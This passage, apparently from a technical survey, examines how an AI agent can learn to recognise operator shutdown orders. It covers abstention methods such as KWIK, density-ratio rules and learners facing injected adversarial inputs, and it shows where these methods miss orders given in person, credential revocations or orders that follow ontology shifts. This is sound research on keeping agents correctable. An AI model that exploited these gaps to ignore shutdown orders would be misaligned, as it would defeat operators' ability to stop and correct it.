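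The designer can't always fix this by deleting the timestamp, because the date can affect whether an order is valid. For example, an operator who left the company in March has no authority in April. Other details, such as the software version or the length of the log file, cause the same trouble, and the designer has to decide which of them the agent can safely ignore.

Ignoring too much is also a mistake. In the worked case, suppose the designer merges the second and third kinds of state into one category, "communications fault", with a training probability of 0.1 and a predicted probability of 0.4. With k = 5, the agent uses its classifier in this category with probability 0.167, which is 25 times as often as before for states where the button and network are both dead. With k = 20, it always uses the classifier, so the merger removes the warning.

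The merger also violates the rule's assumption that c(x) is the same in training and in use. In training, 99% of communications faults were simple network failures, compared with 75% at the new site. If the classifier errs only when the button has also failed, its average cost per fault will be 25 times higher at the new site.

### Why a low density need not mean an unusual state

When a measurement can take any value in a range, as a voltage or a length of time can, each exact value has probability zero, so we have to use probability density instead. A common novelty detection method, simpler than Taylor's rule, estimates the density of the training data and flags any input where it is low. The choice of units affects whether this method flags the right inputs.

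Suppose the agent records the time since the last message. In training, these gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so short gaps are the most common. The designer could express each gap in hours or as the logarithm of the number of hours, and both contain the same information.

| Gap | Density, in hours | Density, in log hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
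| 1 hour | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 hours | 0.007 | 0.034 |

A detector that flags any gap with a density below 0.01 will flag the five-hour gap in the first case and the one-second gap in the second. The logarithm spreads the shortest gaps over a much wider range, which lowers their density. In general, replacing x with f(x) divides the density by |f′(x)| (or, with several variables, by the factor by which f stretches volume near x). The probability that a gap falls within a given range doesn't change (for gaps under two seconds, it is about 1 in 1,000 in both cases), but somebody has to choose the range.

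Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some continuous and reversible re-description gives them densities in that order. With two or more variables, a re-description can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These results assume that the density is known perfectly, so more data can't help. In one of their examples, a mostly black image contains a few white pixels that any person would pick out. The white pixels all have nearly the same colour values, so their density is as high as that of the black ones, and the detector flags only a particular dark grey.

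Experiments had already found such failures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where lower figures mean higher density. New photographs from CIFAR-10 scored 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, so the model assigned a higher density to the house numbers than to the kind of picture it was trained on. Two other types of model did the same. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. This caught several of the difficult cases, but Le Lan and Dinh's results apply to this method too.

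Estimating density in a trained classifier's internal features, instead of in raw pixels, may work better in practice. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this with an image classifier and report results that match the best existing detectors. Some pairs of datasets were still hard to separate. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and the similar CIFAR-10 as the novel data, a random familiar image had a higher density than a random novel one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

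Taylor's rule avoids part of this problem because it uses a ratio of two densities. Switching from hours to log hours changes p_train and p_test by the same factor, which cancels out. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, but point out that the designer must then supply the second distribution, which amounts to an explicit guess about where anomalies will appear. A designer with no idea what to expect might make p_test uniform. The rule then depends only on the training density, and the choice of units matters again, because a distribution uniform in hours isn't uniform in log hours. Järve and colleagues prove that flagging low densities is the best possible method if novel inputs are uniform in the chosen description. They hope such a description always exists, but leave that to future work.

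Nor does the cancellation help with timestamps or merged categories. Both change what information the description contains, and a reversible change of units doesn't.

### Later work that needs no prediction

Taylor's rule treats every rare state as a possible disaster because it has no information about where the classifier makes errors. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, show that with this information, the best score for deciding when to abstain is the density of correctly classified inputs divided by the density of wrongly classified ones. They estimate both densities from labelled training data, which works only if the classifier makes some errors there. A shutdown concept that has settled on rule B makes no errors on the drills, so the drills provide no data for estimating the second density.

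Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, come closest to repairing Taylor's rule. Their learner knows neither p_train nor p_test. It receives n labelled training states and n unlabelled states from use, and chooses where to abstain so as to minimise its worst-case cost over every rule in the version space. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs k, now a fraction of 1, its expected cost is at most

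min over d ≥ 1 of: k · Σ max{0, p_test(x) − d · p_train(x)} + d · ε

where ε is a standard bound on the error rate for states like those in training. This is Taylor's worst-case cost with ε in place of 1, except that d can't go below 1. (In the worked case with k = 5, that restriction would raise the cost from 2.33 to 2.5.) So the learner loses almost nothing by not knowing the two distributions. For the five shutdown rules and n = 10,000, ε is about 0.6%. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for PQ learning, because Kalai and Kanade count the cost of abstaining in use instead of limiting rejections on the training distribution. The bound holds without any randomising, which deals with another of the defects on Taylor's list.

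The learner still flags fewer unusual states when the penalty for asking a question is high. Take the batch from the Rejectron example, with 960 ordinary states, 25 orders given in person and 15 replayed stop messages, and suppose again that the learner has picked B and the true rule is V. If the penalty for a question is less than half the penalty for an error, the learner returns ⊥ for all 40 unusual states. If it is 0.6 of the penalty for an error, the learner returns ⊥ for 10 of the 25 orders and "no order" for the other 15 and all the replays. The worst case is then 15 errors, whether the true rule is V or M. To reduce it by one error, the learner would have to ask about one more order and one replay, which adds a penalty equal to 1.2 errors.

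Kalai and Kanade leave open what to do when states arrive one at a time, or when no rule in the class is right. Taylor's rule avoids the second problem. If V is not in the class, the learner misses all 25 orders given in person, however small the penalty for asking, while Taylor's rule would abstain on all of them.

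## Streams that mix ordinary and planted inputs

Kalai and Kanade's learner needs a batch of states before it can choose where to abstain, but a deployed agent has to respond to each state as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that takes one input at a time and either answers or abstains. Some of the inputs are ordinary and an adversary plants the rest, but the learner isn't told which are which.

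### The injected-input model

Before the run starts, the adversary chooses a probability distribution for ordinary inputs and a true rule from the hypothesis class. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary either injects any input it likes or lets nature draw one from the distribution.
2. The learner sees the input and returns a label or ⊥.
3. The learner receives the true label, which is correct even if the input was injected.

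Two kinds of error count against the learner. A *mistake* is a wrong label on any input, and a *wrong abstention* is answering ⊥ on an ordinary input. Abstaining on an injected input is never an error, however many inputs the adversary injects.

A stream that mixes ordinary and planted inputs resembles the experience of an agent that spends most of its time in routine operation and occasionally meets something odd. The theory doesn't depend on why a state is strange, so an injected state could come from an intruder, a fire or a dead network. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to its driver when it meets weather or road signs outside its training.

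The routine states fit the model less well, because it treats them as independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent's state usually resembles its state a second earlier, and its routine changes over the years. We could count every state that breaks the pattern as injected. The best limits on mistakes would still hold, because their proofs assume only that the labels are correct and that the true rule is in the class. But abstentions on those states would not count against the agent, so after enough drift it could ask about every state without violating its guarantee.

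It is also generous to assume that every input gets a correct label. If an operator labelled every state, the agent would not need a shutdown concept, and real operators make errors. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) allows noisy labels. Each input gets its label at random, with a probability that depends on the input, and mistakes count against the true target instead of the noisy label. This covers operators who sometimes make errors, but not an intruder who can falsify their labels.

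### What free abstentions buy

In the earlier example, an adversary who lowered a button one step at a time forced a KWIK learner to ask 999 questions about 1,000 candidate depths. If the threshold can be any real number, the same adversary can keep a KWIK learner asking forever, or cause a learner that never declines to answer to be wrong in every round.

In the injected-input model, a learner that abstains whenever its surviving rules disagree makes no mistakes about the button. Over T rounds, it makes at most about 2·ln T wrong abstentions on average, or about 28 in a million rounds. It still abstains whenever the adversary plants an input on which the rules disagree, but those abstentions aren't counted as errors.

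After n ordinary button positions, the newest can be in doubt only if it is the closest to the threshold on its own side, since a closer one would already have settled its label. At most two of the n positions are the closest on their side, and each of the n is equally likely to be the newest, so the chance of a wrong abstention is at most 2/n. Summing 2/n over the run gives the logarithmic bound. Injected positions can't raise this chance, because their correct labels only narrow the range in doubt.

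Few classes are this convenient. For learners that never make mistakes, the growth in wrong abstentions depends on the class's *star number*. This is the largest s for which there are s inputs and a central rule such that, for each input, some other rule in the class differs from the central rule on that input and none of the others. Wrong abstentions grow at most like s·ln T if the star number is finite, but can grow in proportion to T if it is infinite. Thresholds have a star number of 2. The secret code of 20 binary digits has a star number of 1,048,575, because changing the code can make any one of the wrong codes right while the others stay wrong. Even intervals, such as an unknown range of voltages on a stop line, have an infinite star number.

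Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner make a few mistakes and learn from them. Suppose two ranges of voltage count as orders, and one of them hardly ever appears in ordinary traffic. A learner that must be certain abstains on nearly every new voltage, because the rare range might include it. A less strict learner looks at the nearest labelled voltage on each side and, if both have the same label, gives the new voltage that label. It makes at most two mistakes, and its number of wrong abstentions grows only with the logarithm of T. But the first order in the rare range will probably have non-orders on both sides, so the learner will label it "no order".

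### Measuring what is still undecided

Extending this idea to other classes requires a measure of how much the learner's surviving rules leave undecided. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can label the set in every possible way. Its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The five shutdown rules have a d of 2, and they shatter the pair 011 (a remote order) and 101 (a button press while the network is down). The rule "B and M" returns "no order" for both inputs, V returns "order" for both, B returns "order" only for 101, and M returns "order" only for 011.

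For a version space H′, the *shattering probability* ρₖ(H′) is the chance that H′ shatters k inputs drawn independently from the ordinary distribution. So ρ₁ is the chance that the surviving rules disagree about an ordinary input. For larger k, ρₖ measures uncertainty about several inputs jointly.

When an input arrives, the learner compares the version spaces it would have if the label were "order" and if it were "no order". If both would still be large, it abstains, because a mistake might barely reduce its uncertainty. Otherwise it returns the label that leaves the larger version space. If that answer is wrong, the true label leaves the smaller one, so every mistake substantially reduces its uncertainty.

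Goel and colleagues' learner starts with k = d and abstains if both labels would keep at least 60% of ρₖ, so each mistake cuts ρₖ by at least 40%. Once ρₖ has fallen to 1/Tᵏ, the learner moves on to k − 1, and at the end it answers only when all its rules agree. It makes at most d²·ln T mistakes and 6d wrong abstentions on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, those limits are about 1,400 and 60.

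The learner rarely abstains on ordinary inputs because if some k inputs are shattered whichever label x has, then H′ must shatter those k inputs and x together. For an ordinary x, this happens with average probability ρₖ₊₁, which the learner has already made tiny before it starts reducing ρₖ. An adversary can easily find inputs for which both version spaces stay large, but the learner isn't penalized for abstaining on those.

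### A known distribution: 480 mistakes in a million

Goel and colleagues conjectured that the factor d² could be d. Blanchard and colleagues, a group that includes Goel, proved this by combining all the shattering probabilities into one potential:

Θ(H′) = 1 + β·ρ₁(H′) + β²·ρ₂(H′) + … + βᵈ·ρ_d(H′)

The designer chooses β > 0. The learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three-quarters of Θ, and otherwise returns the label that leaves more. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ, never falls below 1 while the true rule survives, and drops by at least a quarter with each mistake. Hence

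mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

For abstentions, the fact about shattering implies that an ordinary input leaves both version spaces this large with probability at most 2/β. The expected number of wrong abstentions is therefore at most 2T/β. With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the two bounds are:

| β | Mistakes, at most | Wrong abstentions, at most (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 720 | 0.002 |
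| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 16 | 98 | 125,000 |
| 2 | 38 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.029 | 0.99 | 69,000,000 |

Wrong abstentions are much easier to reduce than mistakes. Once β falls to 2, the abstention bound already allows the learner to abstain in every round. With d = 10, the mistake bound drops below one only when β is under 0.0292, where the abstention bound is 69 times the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. Even with d = 1, a mistake bound below one requires β < 1/3, and the abstention bound is then more than six times the number of rounds.

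The five shutdown rules illustrate the kind of mistake the learner makes. Suppose ordinary traffic is 98% normal operation (000), 1% remote orders (011) and 1% button presses while the network is down (101). The learner knows these frequencies but not yet the labels. With β = 1,000,000, ρ₁ is 0.02 and ρ₂ is 0.0002, so Θ is about 200 million. The next input is 001, in which the operator gives the order in person because the button and network are both dead. If the label is "order", only rule V survives and Θ drops to 1. If it is "no order", the other four rules survive and still shatter 011 and 101, so Θ doesn't change. The learner therefore wrongly returns "no order".

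That mistake settles the whole shutdown concept for the learner at once, but it also means the learner missed an order. With β at 14 or lower, the learner would have abstained. It would also have abstained, for any β, if ordinary traffic contained only the drill states 000 and 111, because the rules agree on both, so Θ is already 1 and a mistake can't reduce it. Whether this learner asks about an unusual order therefore depends on how much it still has to learn about ordinary ones.

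The guarantee also assumes the learner knows the distribution extremely well. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, point out that Goel and colleagues let the learner look up the exact value of any function of the distribution. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the 2023 learner has to recognise when a probability falls to 10⁻⁶⁰, which is far too small to estimate directly from samples.

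### An unknown distribution

A learner that doesn't know the distribution might try to estimate shattering probabilities from its history, by holding out one labelled state at a time and counting how often the remaining labels leave that state undecided. Injected copies make this estimate too low. For example, the misconfigured server sends the same signed stop message every night. When the learner holds out one copy, the other copies settle its label. As copies accumulate, the estimated uncertainty falls towards zero, although the learner knows no more about ordinary states than before.

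Goel and colleagues avoided this for classes with VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. Over T rounds, their learner for VC dimension 1 makes at most 2·√(T·ln T) mistakes and at most √(T·ln T) wrong abstentions. For a million rounds, these limits are about 7,400 and 3,700.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension d. Their method builds a separate learner for each possible guess about which early rounds were ordinary, up to a certain number of rounds. One guess must be right, and its learner has a clean sample for estimating shattering probabilities. A voting scheme then does nearly as well as that learner without identifying it. The designer picks α between 0 and 1/3, and over T rounds the method makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and roughly d²·T^(1−α) wrong abstentions.

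Blanchard and colleagues improved this to order T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) wrong abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. Their learner looks for sets of past states whose labels would be completely undecided if it held them out. It takes a weighted sum over these sets without dividing by the length of the history, so the server's copies can't dilute the total. The proof only needs the ordinary states to arrive in random order, not to be independent draws. Setting the two kinds of error equal gives a total of order √(dT), which is about 3,200 for d = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

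### Why nobody can do much better

Edelman and Goel proved that not knowing the distribution can make a learner do worse. Their hard class has VC dimension 1, and a chain of command can illustrate it. Each officer on the chain has 1,000 subordinates and delegates the power to stop the agent to exactly one of them. An order is valid if its sender is on the chain.

The adversary splits a million rounds into 1,000 blocks. In each block, the messages come from random subordinates of the next officer down the chain. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary traffic and the rest are injected, but the learner can't tell which is which. An abstention therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting against it. If the learner answers "no order" to a sender it hasn't heard from before, the chance that this sender is the delegate is at least 1 in 1,000. Finding one delegate doesn't help the learner find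 the next. So the abstentions that count and the wrong answers must add up to several hundred over the run, and over T rounds to at least a fixed multiple of √T. The learner's best guess about an unfamiliar sender is always "no order", so its wrong answers are missed orders.

Yu and Blanchard extended this to the whole trade-off. For a class with VC dimension 1 and any α from 0 to 1, every learner faces some stream on which it averages at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions. In a million rounds, a learner that averages less than one mistake on every stream must wrongly abstain at least 15,625 times on some stream. To average less than 1/32 of a mistake, it must wrongly abstain in at least half of all rounds. Blanchard and colleagues then proved that for each VC dimension d, some class forces T^α mistakes or dT^(1−α) wrong abstentions (capped at T). This matches their learner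 except for constants, which are so large that for d = 10 and a million rounds, the lower bound on the total is only about 3 errors.

These results rule out a general method that keeps both counts small without knowing the distribution, but good results are still possible for particular shutdown concepts. For example, the learner of button thresholds doesn't need the distribution, makes no mistakes, and wrongly abstains about 28 times in a million rounds.

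### Adversaries who react, and missing labels

For the learner that doesn't know the distribution, the guarantee on wrong abstentions holds only against an *oblivious* adversary, who fixes all the injected inputs in advance. An intruder who watches how the agent responds is *adaptive*, and so is an environment that the agent's own actions change. The bounds for a known distribution also hold against adaptive adversaries.

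For an unknown distribution, the proof relies on shuffling the ordinary inputs while the injected ones stay in place. If the adversary reacts to what it sees, a different order of ordinary inputs could lead to different injections, and the argument fails. Blanchard and colleagues recover nearly the same trade-off for classes with additional structure, including linear rules. But for linear rules with p features, the bound on mistakes gains a term of order p⁵·(ln T)⁵. With two features and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million before constants, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at this scale. It remains open whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive adversaries.

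Goel and colleagues' learner for a known distribution keeps its guarantee even if it gets no label after abstaining. Blanchard and colleagues show that losing these labels does little harm when the distribution is unknown and the adversary is oblivious. Their motivating example is a processor that can either predict which way a program will branch and start work early, or wait until the branch is known. A wrong prediction wastes some work, and the processor soon detects the error.

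An agent that asks its operator gets the opposite feedback, with a label when it abstains and possibly none when it answers. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study this arrangement without separating ordinary inputs from injected ones. They compare the learner with whichever classifier in a class abstains least while making no errors. For any μ above 0 and up to 1, their learner makes at most T^μ mistakes over T rounds and up to roughly T^(1−μ) more abstentions than that classifier, even against an adaptive adversary. With μ = 1/4 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 32 mistakes and 32,000 extra abstentions. They also show that this dependence on T is the best possible.

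Blanchard and colleagues' learner for a known distribution needs even less feedback, since it updates only after mistakes. An operator could provide that feedback by complaining whenever the agent ignores an order. But in 001 the agent returns "no order" to somebody standing in front of it, and a complaint from the same person is another order in the same form. For the feedback to work, the agent would have to accept this complaint as a label after rejecting the original order.

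### What "few mistakes" is worth

If one state in 100,000 contains an unusual order, a learner limited to 480 mistakes in a million rounds could miss all ten such orders and stay far below its limit. The theorem doesn't restrict when mistakes occur, and the rule for answering makes them likely in states such as 001, where the true label would eliminate most of the surviving rules.

Suppose a wrong abstention, which means asking the operator about an ordinary state, carries a penalty of 1 and a mistake carries a penalty of 1,000. Again with d = 10, a million rounds and a known distribution, the total penalty allowed by the two bounds is smallest when β is about 58. The bounds then allow 142 mistakes and 34,000 wrong abstentions, for a total penalty of about 176,000, compared with a million for asking about every state. Once the penalty for a mistake reaches about 10,000, the smallest total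 is a million, so the guarantee is no better than asking every time, even before counting the questions about injected states.

A missed order that lets an agent do permanent damage could easily be more than 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary question. For orders like that, the useful guarantee is a small probability of making even one mistake. Yu and Blanchard's result implies that, for their hard class, a learner that doesn't know the distribution can get this guarantee only by abstaining on half of all states or more.

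## When the right concept is missing from the learner's hypotheses

The KWIK guarantee and every limit on mistakes in the injected-input model assume that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses. But operators change how they do things, and a designer listing candidate rules can't include a way of giving orders that nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose the operators in the B, M, V example start ordering shutdown by revoking the agent's credentials, the keys that let it log in to other systems. Let N be 1 when somebody has revoked them. In such an order the button is up, no message has arrived and nobody confirms anything, so B, M and V all stay 0. With N as a fourth digit, the drills covered 0000 and 1110, and the new order is 0001. The true rule is now "V or N", which fits both training labels.

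A learner's behavior in 0001 depends on whether the agent records N and whether any of its rules uses N. The correct answer is "order" in every row of the table.

| Case | Methods that answer when all surviving rules agree | Density rule | Narrow boundaries around both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not record N | no order | no order | no order |
| It records N, but no rule uses N | no order | ⊥ | ⊥ |
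| "V or N" is among its rules | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

In the first case, the agent describes the state as 000, which is also how it describes ordinary operation. No rule for abstaining can separate two states with the same description.

In the second case all five rules return "no order", so the KWIK learner never abstains and could miss revocations for years. The zero-error strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener, Rejectron, and Kalai and Kanade's learner fail in the same way, because they abstain only where surviving rules disagree. Learners in the injected-input model receive the true label afterwards. That label would eliminate all five rules at once, and a careful version of the enumeration algorithm reports a failure when no rule is left. This alarm is useful, but it comes after the agent has missed the order.

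The density rule abstains because 0001 never occurred in training. The narrow learner abstains because both of its boundaries require N = 0, the only value N had in the training examples.

An agent that reads raw logs or camera images may record N even if nobody meant it to, because it takes in many details that no designer listed. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to distinguish types of bug on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate because the slides for different bugs had been made on different days and had bubbles of different sizes. A failed login would similarly leave a trace in an agent's logs, so an agent that works from raw data is more likely to be in the second case than the first.

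The last two columns also depend on N being 0 throughout training. If the credentials had lapsed for a minute every night and the operator had labelled those states "no order", 0001 would already have a known label, and every method would return it. In that case the operators would have changed the true rule, which none of these guarantees covers.

### Learning from the answer

The learner returns ⊥ in state 0001, which gets the agent through the first revocation. The operator then labels the state "order", and the learner has to handle that label.

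The narrow learner handles it badly because the known orders, 1110 and 0001, share no feature value, so its "order" boundary widens to include every state, as in the earlier example with "B or M". A designer could repair this by allowing separate boundaries for "order", one around the drills and one around revocations, but the learner would then generalise less from each.

The density rule has a different problem. As labelled revocations enter the training data, 0001 stops being rare, and the agent starts to rely on a classifier that still has no rule for N. Retesting the classifier on the new data would show that its errors had become more serious, but a ratio of densities would not.

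The narrow learner and the density rule would also abstain if the new fourth feature were harmless, such as the colour of the server room's walls. The narrow learner soon stops abstaining over such features. Each time it abstains and receives a label, the boundary for that label drops at least one required feature, so with n binary features and one starting example of each label, it abstains at most 2n times, or 8 when n is 4. Because it learns so quickly, a single label can remove a needed warning. Suppose credentials sometimes expire by accident, and the true rule is that a revocation counts as an order only if an operator did it. If the agent records N but not who caused it, and the operator labels one accidental expiry "no order", the "no order" boundary stops requiring N = 0 and the next real revocation falls inside it.

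### What a longer list of rules costs

The KWIK learner does well in the third case because "V or N" is on its list. It abstains in 0001, and the operator's answer leaves only the true rule. It still abstains there if the operator has already labelled 1010 "order" and 1000 "no order". Those labels used to be enough to settle on V, but now both V and "V or N" fit them.

Adding this one rule raises the maximum number of questions an adversary can force only from three to four. But the designer already knew about revocation when adding it. To cover a signal that nobody has thought of, the list has to include rules for many signals that will never matter.

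The hypotheses could include every possible rule, but then the learner could only memorise labels. With 24 binary features, it might have to request labels for nearly 17 million states.

A middle course is to assume that an order is valid if V = 1 or if any signal on an unknown list, drawn from 20 candidates, is active. If the signals come on one at a time, 20 questions are enough to identify the list. But an adversary can activate ten at once, a different ten each time, and make every such state a valid order. This reverses the earlier construction for conjunctions and forces the same 184,756 questions.

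So a designer has to judge which signals operators could plausibly use as orders in future, and the training data contain little evidence about this. Adding rules is still worthwhile, because a wrong rule causes unnecessary questions until a label eliminates it, whereas leaving out the true rule can cause missed orders that nobody ever corrects.

### When the agent's description of the world changes

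So far the agent has kept B, M and V and either gained a feature or failed to. An ontological shift can also change the features that the shutdown concept already uses. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) discusses agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world. If such an agent replaces its model, its old goal may no longer be well defined. Stuart Armstrong (2020) uses "model splintering" for the wider problem, in which features and concepts that work in one model break down in another. A shutdown concept can fail in the same way, and how each method behaves depends on whether the new model removes a feature, splits it or merges it with another.

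Suppose an upgrade drops V because the agent can predict its work just as well without tracking who is authorised. States 000 and 001 now have the same description, as in the first case of the table. If the designer also deletes the rule that mentions V, the learner becomes more confident. The five rules agreed in two of the original eight states, but the four remaining rules agree in two more: 001, where the operator gives the order in person, and 110, where the intruder has a stolen key. Anyone monitoring how often the agent asked for help would see fewer requests and might take that for progress.

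Splitting one feature into two makes the old rules ambiguous. Suppose the new model represents the button as two features, one for whether the switch is down and one for whether the controller has registered a press, and the two had the same value in every drill. Rule B could now mean the first feature, the second, both or either. The same goes for B in "B and M" and "B or M", so five rules become 14. If the designer keeps all 14, a KWIK learner will abstain when the switch is down but the controller has registered nothing. But if the designer translates B only as "the controller has registered a press", the learner will confidently return "no order" when someone is holding down a button with a broken wire. The density rule and the narrow boundaries abstain in that state in both cases, provided the agent records both features.

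A merger can be worse than a removal because it makes the labels contradict one another. Suppose the new model has a single feature for "something has told the agent to stop", which is 1 whenever M or V is 1. The replayed message (010) and the order in person (001) then become the same state. Only the second is an order, so no rule that uses the new model's features can be right about both. A KWIK learner that gets labels for both will eliminate every rule. The density rule would abstain at first, but once the misconfigured server has filled the logs with replays, an operator's order will look like another replay.

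The density rule and the narrow boundaries also require the old training states to be described in the new terms. The agent can do this with the new model if it kept its raw logs and video. If it kept only the values of B, M and V, every state will count as new and it will always abstain, as it would if its state descriptions included a timestamp.

De Blanc looked for a translation between the two models that makes corresponding states behave as similarly as possible, then used it to transfer the goal. This may work for a button and a set of voltages, but it is less promising for V, because a replayed stop message and a genuine one can have identical effects on every machine in the building and differ only in whether somebody had the authority to send them. The method also matches every new state to an old one, even when the match is poor, so the designer would have to add a threshold for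 match quality below which the agent returns ⊥.

### Guarantees for a class that is wrong

As Balsubramani points out, the KWIK requirement makes no sense if the target lies outside the hypothesis class, so a guarantee for that situation has to allow some error. Szita and Szepesvári's *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* gives such a guarantee for learners that predict numbers. According to Gangrade and colleagues, some hypothesis in the class must match the true function to within Δ, and the learner must know Δ. Its answers may be off by up to about 2Δ.

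The 2 is easiest to explain when the class is finite and the labels have no noise. The learner keeps each hypothesis that has been within Δ of every label so far. If the remaining hypotheses' outputs on a new input all fit in a range of width 2Δ, the learner returns the midpoint, which is at most Δ from the good hypothesis's output and so at most 2Δ from the truth. Otherwise it returns ⊥ and sees the label. No label can be within Δ of both the highest and lowest outputs, so each label seen this way eliminates at least one hypothesis, and the learner returns ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, as before.

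This relaxation suits a class that is slightly wrong everywhere, but the class in the shutdown example is completely wrong in a few states. If "order" is 1 and "no order" is 0, all five rules output 0 in state 0001, where the truth is 1. Measured at the worst state, Δ is therefore 1, and an answer that may be off by 2Δ, or 2, is worthless. Rules that output probabilities do only slightly better. With the penalties used for Chow's rule, the agent should return "no order" only if the probability of an order is below 0.001. Establishing that within an error of 2Δ requires Δ to be below 0.0005.

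*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* shows that an efficient learner under this relaxation still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues warn that the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

In the road example, stretches described by [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] cost 3 and 1, so with an exact linear rule the stretch [0, 1, 1] had to cost 2. If every cost may instead differ from the best linear rule by up to 0.1, that rule's value for [0, 1, 1] could be anything from 1.8 to 2.2, and the true cost anything from 1.7 to 2.3. An answer of 2 may then be off by 0.3, more than the allowed 0.2, so the learner has to ask about a stretch whose cost it could previously calculate.

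The number of such questions can grow exponentially with the dimension. In 100 dimensions, for example, there is a set of millions of inputs of length 1 whose directions are all at least 60 degrees apart, counting opposite directions as the same. Suppose the learner has asked about all but one of them and the label was 0 every time. A linear rule that points along the last direction can equal 2Δ there and stay between −Δ and Δ on the others, so the labels don't exclude that rule or the one with the opposite sign. The last input's true label could therefore be 3Δ or −3Δ, and no answer is within 2Δ of both. The learner has to ask about every input in the set, whereas 100 questions would be enough if the truth were exactly linear.

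For yes-or-no labels, Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that the true labels differ from some rule in the class on at most *l* inputs. They show that for some finite classes, any learner that abstains only finitely often must still make at least *l* mistakes. For example, if the class has just one rule and there are infinitely many possible inputs, the learner must eventually start answering new ones, and an adversary can place the exceptions among those it answers. For some infinite classes, the minimum rises to *l* + *d*, where *d* is the number of mistakes an adversary could force on a learner that always answers if the class contained the true rule.

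If revocations only happen while B, M and V are 0, then "V or N" differs in practice from V in one state, so *l* is 1. A learner that allows for one exception anywhere has 75 rules that fit the drills, instead of five. Some of the 75 disagree in each unseen state, so a learner allowed no mistakes has to ask about every new state, at least until it finds the exception. If it is allowed one mistake, it could make it by missing the first revocation.

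PQ learning has a similar limit, the √(η/8) bound for classes in which no rule is perfect.

### Asking at random

Gangrade and colleagues measure their learner against the error-free rule that abstains least, and they let the candidate rules themselves return ⊥ (abstain). The class always includes a rule that abstains on everything, so at least one rule is always error-free. Abstaining can then be a permanent policy for some states, whereas a KWIK learner abstains on a state only until it becomes certain.

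Their basic algorithm removes a rule once the learner has seen it give a wrong label, but does not penalise a rule for abstaining. It also returns ⊥ at random in a share p of rounds, even if all the rules that give a label agree. The KWIK learner does not ask these random questions. Suppose the class contains the five shutdown rules and the rule that always abstains, and p is 1%. When the operators start to revoke credentials, the learner returns "no order" until one of its random questions falls on a revocation. On average, it misses 99 orders before this happens. The answer then eliminates all five shutdown rules, and the learner abstains from then on.

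The outcome is less drastic if the class includes a candidate such as "V, but ⊥ whenever N = 1". The learner keeps that rule, and the agent works as before except that it asks about revocations. The designer needs to suspect that N matters but doesn't need to know how. If the agent doesn't record N, however, the only error-free rules abstain in ordinary operation, so the agent asks about nearly everything it does.

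Random questions are a sensible addition to any of these methods because they don't depend on the learner noticing that anything is wrong. They are much better at finding a recurring error than a single one. If an order comes only once, the agent asks about it with probability p.

In 2016, Taylor and colleagues judged that KWIK learning relies on a strong realizability assumption. They wanted a learner that detects when the world contains patterns none of its hypotheses can model well, and flags its predictions accordingly. They thought agnostic KWIK learning handled only some forms of this problem. They also suggested replacing separate hypotheses with one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Guarantees might then require only a "grain of truth", meaning that the distribution is a mixture that includes a good distribution. This is a weaker requirement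 than having the right rule on a list, but some part of the mixture would still have to allow for the possibility that a revocation is an order.

### Could a cautious learner extend the concept by itself?

A learner could perhaps work out how the shutdown concept applies to a new model of the world without anyone listing the possibilities. AI alignment researchers call this *automated ontology identification*. The procedure takes a learned model and some labelled examples and finds whatever in the model corresponds to a human concept. One argument holds that no such procedure can be both safe and useful, because a procedure that was both would be implausibly powerful.

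The argument starts from a yes-or-no question and a set of easy cases that people can label without error. The procedure has to meet two conditions:

- It never returns "yes" when the true answer is "no". (The opposite error is allowed.)
- It returns "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

For an agent meant to obey shutdown orders, "yes" should mean "no order has been given, so carry on", because a wrong "yes" is then a missed order.

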